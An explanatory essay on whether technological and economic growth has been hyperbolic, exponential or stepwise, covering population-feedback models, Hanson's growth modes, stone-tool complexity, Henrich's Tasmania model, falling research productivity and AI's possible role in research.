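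*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* considers a case in which 1 per cent of pairs are useful and each pair is tested once. The original 100 ideas yield 49 more. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61. If we continue the calculation, the stock grows by 49, 41 and 52 per cent in the first three rounds, then by 90 and 219 per cent in the next two. Someone who saw only the early rounds could easily mistake the growth for exponential.

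Ricard Solé and colleagues, in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, write the simplest version as dN/dt = μN², where N is the number of inventions and μ is the rate at which pairs combine successfully. This is again growth with φ equal to 2. When they fitted a curve of this type to US patents after 1980, it reached infinity in 2027. But they had to choose which part of the series to fit, and changes in patent office policy affected the counts.

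The biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", a broader version of the idea, is everything that could be made next from what already exists. The model in *The TAP equation* (2022) counts combinations of any number of things, makes larger combinations harder to achieve and lets some existing things disappear. The total usually grows slowly for a long time and then shoots up. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) proposes that this roughly describes the growing complexity of tools since *Australopithecus*. A rough match is a weak test, because even a plain exponential looks flat and then steep on an ordinary graph.

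People have to find out which combinations work. Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn a huge supply of potential ideas into usable ones. Ten thousand ideas form about 50 million pairs. If researchers can test only a million pairs a year, more ideas won't speed them up, and the pace of invention depends on the number of researchers. Recombination can then keep accelerating invention only with the population feedback or something like it.

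Most combinations may also be no better than what people already have. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats new ideas as random draws from a distribution in which very good ones are rare. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Ten ingredients that can each be included or left out give 1,024 recipes, and the best has an expected quality of about 7.5. Twenty ingredients give about a thousand times as many recipes, but the expected quality of the best only roughly doubles, to about 14.4. The number of possible ideas can therefore grow combinatorially while the usefulness of the best ones grows only exponentially.

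Old inventions can also drop out of use. If this happens so quickly in the patent model that only the most recent inventions can still be combined, the number of usable pairs stops rising. Inventors then add about the same number of patents each year, so growth becomes linear.

*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the evidence that recombination drives progress as limited and often inconclusive. One study it reviews, of more than 500,000 patents, found that those combining a wider range of categories had more variable citation counts. This suggests that unusual combinations are risky, but not that they make the total number of inventions grow hyperbolically.

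### The break after 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. Kremer's estimate of 0.52 percentage points per billion people would imply growth of about 4 per cent for the nearly 8 billion people alive in 2020, but the actual rate was about 1 per cent. World output has also grown more slowly and steadily since 1960 than Roodman's model predicts. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should rise by 46 per cent every time output doubles, but it has not risen by anything close to that in recent decades.

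Defenders of the feedback between population and technology say it broke down because birth rates fell. Kremer includes falling birth rates in a fuller version of the model, where technology eventually improves faster than population can grow. Incomes then rise above subsistence, and at high incomes people have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people. If population then grows at a constant rate, and φ for ideas is below 1, technology settles into the exponential growth that Jones's equation predicts.

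*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same change to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest countries. The change explains well why the old trend ended, although Kremer published this explanation 25 years after population growth had peaked. It explains less convincingly why growth then stayed so steady. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7 per cent. Employing a larger share of the population in research could have made up for slower population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

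Several other writers put the infinity in the first half of this century or soon after. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, and Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, at about 2040. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because hyperbolas fitted to similar data tend to give similar dates. If growth is 3.7 per cent a year and B is between 0.5 and 1, the formula puts infinity 27 to 54 years away. Johansen and Sornette think the infinity marks a change to a different pattern of growth, and that the fall in population growth since about 1970 shows the change has begun.

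Some researchers expect AI to restore the feedback. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that growth can again be faster than exponential if more output leads to more people, and AI systems that do research could take the place of those extra people. A richer economy could build more computers, run more AI researchers on them and use their ideas to become richer still, without having to wait for children to grow up. Davidson examines whether this could produce "explosive growth", defined as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it in less than three years. AI might also speed up recombination. The model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) assumes that AI helps most with combining ideas from distant fields, which are the hardest to connect.

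Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but the same equations can also produce a collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output in his model rose steeply and then fell to almost nothing. The AI feedback could also stall well before resources ran out. If some necessary part of research still depended on human labour, or on experiments that take a fixed amount of time, that part would limit the pace of research however many AI researchers there were.

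## The case for long standstills and sudden surges

A smooth curve fitted to the years before a surge in growth will predict too little output after it, as Roodman's did for 1820. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson instead modelled world output since two million BCE as a series of growth modes. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

### Hanson's growth modes

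The simplest version of the model adds the growth modes together. Suppose farming produces a thousandth of the world's output and doubles every 900 years, while foraging takes over 200,000 years to double. Farming will catch up with foraging after about ten doublings, or 9,000 years, and from then on the whole economy will grow at close to farming's rate. A surge in total growth can therefore come from a small sector that has been growing steadily for thousands of years, without a sudden invention.

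When Hanson fitted this version to 54 estimates of world output, he needed an extra mode between farming and industry that matches no obvious period of history. He preferred a version that combines an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher a makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson argues that the first change was more abrupt because farmers and foragers competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

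| Mode | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, preferred version | Date it became the largest, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2 per cent on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so we should expect both versions to fit more closely.

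Predictions are a harder test. Using only data up to 1900, the version that adds the modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Output grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version has also done badly since he published it. Its equation implies growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2000, rising towards 11.6 per cent, so output should have doubled again in about 13 years, but it took 19. The version that adds the modes would have predicted about 15.

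Hanson also projected the pattern forward. In the preferred version, each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably starting within about a century. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, this is a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but there is no strong reason to think they do. Hanson based the projection on only two earlier jumps in output and a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

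Roodman objects that the model, taken literally, puts the beginnings of every later revolution two million years ago, when they were too small to measure. He also points out that a series of ever-faster modes would reach infinity in a finite time. For example, if industry lasted for eight doublings of 6.3 years, and each later mode also lasted for eight doublings, each 150 times shorter than in the mode before, the whole series would take about 51 years. Growth would be exponential within each mode but faster than exponential over the whole series. The disagreement is over whether growth was already accelerating between the jumps.

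### The figures before 1700

The figures for early history may be too poor to base an answer on. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700. The confidence interval for B, the exponent that makes the growth rate depend on size, was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 (exponential growth) but not 1, the value in Kremer's simple model.

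Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, and Garfinkel agreed. A value of 0.3 would fall well inside Garfinkel's interval, so the population figures before 1700 are consistent with both exponential growth and a fairly slow hyperbolic acceleration.

In another reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the estimate of the world economy's size in the year 1. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced 13,000-fold growth. Kremer's growth rates imply that population grew only about 40-fold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible.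 Christiano accepts that an error of this size could remove the evidence for acceleration between the beginning of farming and 1500.

Archaeologists can also estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains they find from each period. These counts show separate bursts of growth in several regions, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman calls this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. Christiano is less convinced, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. The bursts begin at different times in different places, and he thinks a smooth acceleration with random disturbances would produce similar-looking graphs. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that the counts are nearly useless for deciding between the two views.

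Christiano's main objection to separate modes is that they have too many free parameters. Someone who can choose three growth rates and the dates of two changes can fit many different histories well. Even if "three exponentials" is as likely in advance as "continuous acceleration", each particular set of rates and dates has only part of that probability. He adds that three plain exponentials fit badly after 1500, where the figures are most reliable.

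Roodman objects that neither Hanson nor Garfinkel stated an error model. If output equals some curve plus an error, any curve will fit, because the error can account for whatever the curve misses. We need to say how large the errors should be and whether one error makes another more likely. For example, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 would leave only positive errors afterwards, which would clearly show that the curve has the wrong shape. Without an error model, Hanson's small average error is much less informative. But requiring one doesn't favour the smooth view. Roodman's own model does specify its errors, and its failure to predict output in 1820 led him to concede that growth may have come in episodes.

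### Was industry a separate event?

Garfinkel relies more on economic historians than on growth curves. He thinks the Industrial Revolution removed some barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop. If population were the main driver, we might expect China to have industrialised before Britain, because China had about 30 times as many people and similar technology. North and South Korea also show that institutions can make growth rates differ about tenfold between countries of similar size.

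The sources of growth changed too. Garfinkel's impression is that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better use of resources, and much less from new machines. Before fossil fuels, people got most of their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much energy each person could use.

Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, since all the differences would have to change together. If education, finance, energy and transport improved at different times, growth would speed up gradually. The historian Robert Allen argues that some of these changes led to others. Trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines encouraged more invention. But growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, before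 coal mattered much, so Allen's account explains the later acceleration better than the earlier one.

In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. The same problem applies to every series for output, since know-how could have been growing quickly in some trades while output hardly moved. Stone tools record know-how more directly and over a far longer period.

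### Three million years of stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the point at which tools became too complex for one person to invent alone. They scored 62 ways of making stone tools. These came from 57 sites, according to The Debrief's *600000 years ago a transfer of ancient knowledge kicked off a sudden*. According to Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, the scorers read published descriptions of each method and checked for 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, turning the core, or striking it with a soft hammer. Each step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeated it, so the score measures the variety of techniques rather than the total amount of work.

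They compared the scores with baselines from toolmaking by other primates, such as chimpanzees, and from experiments in which inexperienced people made tools or researchers struck flakes at random. These baselines ranged from 1 to 6 steps.

Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that the tools stayed within the baselines from 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago. From then until about 600,000 years ago, making them took 4 to 7 steps, and after that it took 5 to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago at the latest.

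The pattern looks like a very long standstill followed by a surge, though the surge was very slow by modern standards. The maximum rose from 7 steps to 18 in 600,000 years, which is about 1.4 doublings. Part of the rise may come from uneven sampling. Most of the sites in the dataset are only a few thousand years old, and the maximum in a large sample tends to be higher than in a small one. The dataset has nothing from South America, Asia or West Africa, and archaeologists tend to describe the most advanced tools at a site in more detail than simple ones.

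The date also depends on the method. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) compared 1,197 groups of artefacts with tools made by primates and by random flaking, and concluded that cumulative culture probably began by about 2 million years ago. The best-supported dates for a speed-up fell within the past million years, but they were sensitive to dating errors and to the larger number of recent sites. The evidence that late tools are more complex than early ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden change 600,000 years ago.

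A different kind of study, Colagè and d'Errico's *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), also points to that period. They considered how people would have had to teach 103 practices and technologies that appeared in the Palaeolithic, the period of early stone tools. They found that people must have been able to explain things openly, perhaps with words and gestures, by at least 600,000 years ago. But they place the crucial change towards modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Their results also depend on archaeologists' judgements of what is hard to learn.

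Some researchers doubt that the earliest toolmakers needed to copy each other's techniques. In experiments, people who had never made stone tools worked out early methods without a demonstration, and capuchin monkeys make sharp flakes by accident while cracking nuts. If early humans also reinvented their techniques in each generation, know-how may not have accumulated at all for the first million years or more. Christiano accepts that zero growth before farming, unlike very slow growth, would undermine the case for continuous acceleration. However, people can copy a technique that they could have invented alone, so a low score doesn't prove that techniques weren't taught. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* also quotes Mesoudi's warning that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have become complex earlier and then rotted away.

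In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Krist Vaesen and Wybo Houkes question the more general belief that technology becomes more complex over time. They argue that studies often cited for this belief don't show an increase in complexity. Lehman's counts show that important discoveries became more frequent, and the historian George Basalla's case studies show that new devices grew out of older ones. The stone-tool scores do measure complexity, using one definition throughout, but the sample is far from representative, and a more complex tool isn't always better.

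The scores also bear on Hanson's theory. He wrote in *Testing My Growth Model* that the forager era should have been one long mode with fairly smooth growth. His population figures do look smooth, rising from 10,000 people two million years before farming to half a million around 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE, with doubling times of about 220,000 and 250,000 years. But these are only three points, and the earliest depends on genetic evidence. Geneticists usually estimate effective population size, which reflects genetic diversity and can fall while the total population grows. A real speed-up in toolmaking 600,000 years ago would count against Hanson's theory without refuting it, because tools could have improved without raising the population much.

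### How a population loses know-how

Long standstills are easier to explain if people keep losing skills as well as inventing them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of this in 2004. In each generation, N people all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. The average change in skill per generation, Δz, is

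Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. The rest of the formula comes from the expected result of the best of N attempts. More people make an unusually good copy more likely, but only in proportion to the logarithm of N. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the distribution Henrich chose for the copies.)

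Skill stays level when the group size N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). With α at 0.2 and β at 0.05, that is about 31 people. Skill improves in larger groups and declines in smaller ones. If the skill is harder to copy, so that α is 0.4, the threshold rises to about 1,670 people.

| People learning from each other | Change per generation, α = 0.2 | Change per generation, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
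| 31 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 100 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| 10,000 | +0.29 | +0.09 |

In this model, skill grows linearly, not exponentially. A thousand people with an α of 0.2 gain 0.17 in every generation, however skilled they already are. If they start at 1, the first doubling takes about six generations and the second about twelve. Doubling the population to 2,000 raises the gain by only about a fifth, whereas in Kremer's model twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Even if the population grew exponentially forever, ln N would rise linearly, so skill would eventually grow roughly as the square of time.

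But skill has no natural unit, which was also the problem with chess ratings. If z is the logarithm of what a person can produce, a steady gain in z means exponential growth in production. We can't tell from Henrich's equation which scale is right.

A modern parallel with a clear unit is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that it grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages across countries and periods, and that a model of this kind gives more useful long-term forecasts. This is the growth equation with φ equal to 0, so the percentage rate should fall over time. Yet American income per person has grown at a steady 2 per cent. If both findings hold, either other sources of growth must have made up the difference or the yearly gains in productivity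 must have become larger at some point.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit of roughly two dozen items was one of the simplest ever recorded. They had no bone tools, fitted clothing or fish hooks, and they didn't eat scaled fish. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains from earlier Tasmanians, so the islanders had lost at least some of these skills.

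Henrich's explanation is that isolation reduced the number of people the Tasmanians could learn from. Suppose making good bone tools has an α of 0.5 and β is still 0.05. The skill then needs about 12,400 people to survive, so a larger connected population could have kept it, but the Tasmanians would gradually have lost it. They would have kept skills with an α of 0.4. These values are only illustrations. Nobody has measured α and β for Tasmanian bone tools, which is a serious weakness because small changes in α change the threshold enormously.

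The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' toolkit was suited to their environment rather than limited by their population. People may stop fishing, and so stop making fishing tools, because other food gives a better return. Studies of other societies have had mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population did. The results may differ because hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups, so a census of one group can badly undercount the people its members learn from.

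*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) challenges Henrich's model for treating skill as a single quantity. The paper instead defines complexity by how closely the parts of a method depend on each other. A late Acheulean technique for making flakes has one more element than the much older Oldowan technique (four instead of three), but two more nested levels of action (six instead of four). When the paper's simulations used this definition, population size mattered much less. Having more people try changes is less useful if a change to one step can ruin the others. So Tasmania is good evidence that a society can lose know-how, but much weaker evidence that a small population was the reason.

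The most basic know-how seems to have been very hard to lose. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This fits Henrich's model, in which a skill that is easy to copy can survive in a small group. But the record could also be continuous without continuous teaching if people kept reinventing the technique.

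### Bursts from a single process

Henrich's model produces steady gains or losses. In 2015 the biologists Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman published a model in which people occasionally make a major invention that doesn't depend on earlier ones. Each major invention quickly leads to a set of related tools, and people can also combine existing tools into new ones. As a result, the number of tools rises in bursts, with long waits between them.

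Losses can be sudden as well. If only a few specialists know a group of techniques, their deaths can remove many of those techniques at once, even in a large population. A change in the environment can make a whole group of tools useless, and people then stop teaching others how to make them.

The same process can look different in populations of different sizes. Suppose each person has a one in ten million chance per year of making a major invention, and each major invention leads to a burst of related tools over the next century. A population of 1,000 would wait 10,000 years on average between major inventions and spend about 99 per cent of its time at a standstill. A population of a million would average one every ten years, so about ten bursts would be under way at any time and the total number of tools would rise fairly smoothly. If the population grew from the first size to the second,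 an archaeologist might conclude that people had begun to invent in a new way, even though only their numbers had changed.

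## The case that new knowledge is getting harder to find

A growing workforce can also hide a fall in what each person achieves. To see how, add research effort, L, to the growth equation:

dK/dt = cLK^φ

Dividing by K gives the percentage growth rate, cLK^(φ−1). Dividing that by L gives research productivity, cK^(φ−1), which is the percentage growth per unit of effort. If φ is below 1, research productivity falls as K rises, and K can keep growing at a constant rate g only if research effort grows at (1 − φ)g.

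In the earlier example, φ is one half, research effort grows by 1 per cent a year and K grows by 2 per cent. After about 140 years, K is 16 times as large and the workforce is four times as large, so each researcher contributes only a quarter as much to K's percentage growth as at the start. A graph of K alone would not show this decline, because K grows exponentially throughout.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

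In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This growth rate, equal to 35 per cent a year, held from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers working to achieve it, estimated from the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7 per cent a year.

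The same pattern appears in farming. According to the magazine Asterisk, crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. The exponents below follow from these figures, assuming nothing else affected growth.

| Technology | Growth per year | Rise in research effort | Implied φ | Researchers needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
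|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 18-fold | 0.8 | 1.14 times as many |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6- to 24-fold | −2.0 to −4.3 | 8 to 39 times as many |

Research productivity fell at a similar yearly rate for chips and crops, but chip researchers got far more for their extra effort. Chip density doubled more than 21 times, while crop yields did not quite double. Exponential growth could continue for a long time if extra research effort yielded as much as it did for chips, but hardly at all if it yielded as little as it did for crops.

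The economists' title suggests that good ideas have become scarce, but that is only one possible explanation for the figures. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* describes three that people proposed at a conference about the paper. Perhaps only the best researchers make progress, and they would have joined the field anyway, so a larger workforce adds little. Perhaps universities now waste researchers' time on grant applications and badly paid temporary jobs. Or perhaps earlier researchers made the easy discoveries. For example, a man discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by studying his own urine, while physicists had to make an unstable isotope in Tennessee, send it to Russia and bombard it with a rare form of calcium in a particle accelerator to discover element 117.

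If extra researchers add less than the first ones did, L should be raised to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the implied φ would rise to about 0.9 for chips and to between −0.5 and −1.6 for crops. The smaller contribution of extra researchers could therefore explain part of the decline, but φ would stay below 1 for any positive power.

The blog's author, Scott Alexander, prefers the third explanation and thinks nobody should have expected anything else. If φ were 1 and each added researcher contributed as much as the last, the growth rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. That number has risen about 25-fold since 1930, when the American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year, so the economy would now be growing by 50 per cent a year. At that rate, someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned around $50 million in 2018. This is a good argument against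 the simplest feedback model, though it doesn't establish how quickly research productivity should fall.

### Ideas that add and ideas that multiply

Bloom and colleagues compare the growth rate, which is a percentage, with the absolute number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this choice of benchmark. Michael Webb, a co-author of the paper, answered at a conference that discoveries about chips naturally produce percentage gains. If a new material makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension, about 5 per cent more of them fit on a chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million.

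The economist Thomas Philippon takes the opposite view of the economy as a whole. NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* summarizes his view as "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." Counting absolute gains makes a large difference for chips. Their density rose more than three million-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose about 190,000-fold. For crops, the yearly gain in yield rose only 1.8-fold while research effort rose at least 6-fold, so each researcher achieved less in both absolute and proportional terms.

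Jones and colleagues argue that productivity grows by constant amounts rather than exponentially. They fitted an exponential and a straight line to American total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict the years up to 2019. The exponential predicted far too much growth, while the straight line was about right. If productivity was 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5 per cent at first but only 1.25 per cent once productivity had doubled. Across 23 countries, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 per cent larger than the straight line's.

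On this view, productivity growth seems to have slowed only because people expect it to be exponential. The fall in research productivity is harder to dismiss. With φ at 0, the equation becomes dK/dt = cL, so yearly gains should have risen in proportion to research effort. American research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, according to Asterisk. If yearly gains stayed the same, each unit of effort now adds a twentieth as much as it did in the 1930s. The true fall may be smaller, because formal R&D covers only a fraction of innovative activity and the figures from before the Second World War are poor.

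The straight line also has breaks. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that the size of the yearly gains changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Productivity can therefore rise steadily for several decades and still accelerate over several centuries. Steady gains are also compatible with faster growth in output per worker, because people accumulate machines and buildings as productivity rises.

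### More patents, less growth

If economic growth is the only measure of ideas, anything that slows growth, including weak competition and new regulations, can look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore counted patents, linking US patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. R&D spending had tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D had risen by about 50 per cent, according to Asterisk.

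The usual decline did appear among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies relied on, but those companies now hold a smaller share of patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, also fell from 73 to 12 per cent. Across all firms, breakthrough patents per R&D dollar tripled. Doubling a firm's R&D was associated with about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and 39 per cent more by 2016, although neither figure proves that the spending caused the patents.

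These results conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than they seem to. Patents per unit of research effort correspond to cK^φ, which rises with K if φ is above 0. Percentage growth per unit of effort is cK^(φ−1), which falls as K rises if φ is below 1. If φ is one half, a fourfold rise in K doubles the first and halves the second. Both groups can therefore be right about chips. Their results conflict where research effort has grown by a larger percentage than the technology, as with crops, because that implies a negative φ.

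Patents cover only some ideas, and patent offices can change their standards. Still, if the average patent had become much less useful, the link between a firm's patents and its growth should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found that it had not. Growth from other sources fell instead. Asterisk attributes the fall to markets, citing research in which less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the returns to R&D in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that innovations also became obsolete sooner. Faster obsolescence may be another cause, because a firm can profit from making a rival's invention worthless while adding little to total output.

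### The burden of knowledge

Researchers may also achieve less because they have more to learn before they start. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) studied the ages at which Nobel laureates and notable inventors did their most important work. Mesoudi reports that the peak age rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Longer lives do not explain the rise, because productivity after 40 fell in the same way in both years. Instead, researchers and inventors lost productive years at the start of their careers, and laureates also received their PhDs about four years later.

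Losing the first six years of a 35-year research career reduces its output by about a sixth. That is far too little to explain an 18-fold fall in research productivity, although having more to learn could also slow researchers down later in their careers.

The burden is clearest in mathematics, because students learn its ideas in roughly the order people discovered them. Mesoudi notes that British children learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians knew by about 2000 BCE, at ages 5 to 7. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century, at 16 to 18. Master's students aged 22 or older learn measure theory, from the beginning of the twentieth century, but little that is newer.

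To study where this might lead, Mesoudi changed Henrich's model so that skills become harder to copy as they become more advanced. If the average shortfall in copying is proportional to the existing level of skill, z, the change per generation is

Δz = −αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill, z, now stops rising at β(0.577 + ln N)/α. With α at 0.02, β at 0.05 and a population, N, of 1,000, the ceiling is about 18.7. A population of a million raises it only to about 36. In Henrich's version, a large enough population could keep improving forever.

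Mesoudi also simulated people who divided a fixed amount of effort between learning and inventing, and who had to learn each idea before the next. Once learning took up all their effort, nobody could add anything new. Real researchers can avoid this by specialising and working in teams, and Benjamin Jones found that teams have grown. Better teaching can also raise the limit. The model gives good reason to expect that new knowledge will take more effort to find, but the limit depends on how much one person has to know.

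### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a change in the kind of work researchers produce. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their idea was that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing the work it was based on. Suppose F later papers cite only the new paper, B cite both it and its references, and R cite only the references. The paper's score is then

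(F − B)/(F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score runs from −1, if every later paper that cites it also cites its sources, to 1, if none of them do. The average score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

Missing data could produce much of that fall. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), found that such papers were more common in the early records, often because the database had missed their references. When they excluded these papers, the decline largely disappeared. If 10 per cent of early papers lacked references and scored 1, while the others always averaged zero, a drop in that share to 1 per cent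 would cut the average score by 90 per cent with no change in science.

Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for these papers. Even so, the original 90 per cent figure does not reliably show how much science has changed. A longer reference list can itself lower a paper's score.

### A straight line in understanding

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. Physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and Chollet thinks they may have learned slightly less in those 50 years than in the previous 50.

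A small simulation illustrates the argument with a field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort, and each chooses the set of discoveries with the greatest total impact that those points can cover. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet describes this as an exponential fall, which exponential growth in resources would offset, making progress linear.

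The simulation's printed numbers do not fall exponentially. In an exponential fall, each researcher would achieve the same proportion of what the previous one did, but the second achieves 39 per cent as much as the first and the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. The simulation also assumes that researchers know the value and cost of every discovery in advance. Chollet accepts that new fields open up, but assumes they become harder to find in the same way. So the simulation supports diminishing returns within a fixed field, but the claim that understanding grows linearly still rests on one scientist's impression.

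Chollet applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but each one matters less than the last, so its progress eventually slows towards zero unless it gets exponentially more computing power. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential for a while if many important discoveries are left.

### AI as extra research effort

AI has recently made some very hard discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Even if people take years to understand the proofs, both long searches for an answer have ended.

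A field can also run out of discoveries. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n^ω steps, and over decades people had lowered ω from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim that its AI lowered ω to 2.25 and then proved that it can go no lower. If the claim is correct, AI made more progress on ω in a few weeks than people had made in recent decades, but nobody can improve it again.

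AI may also be speeding up research on AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, examined 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

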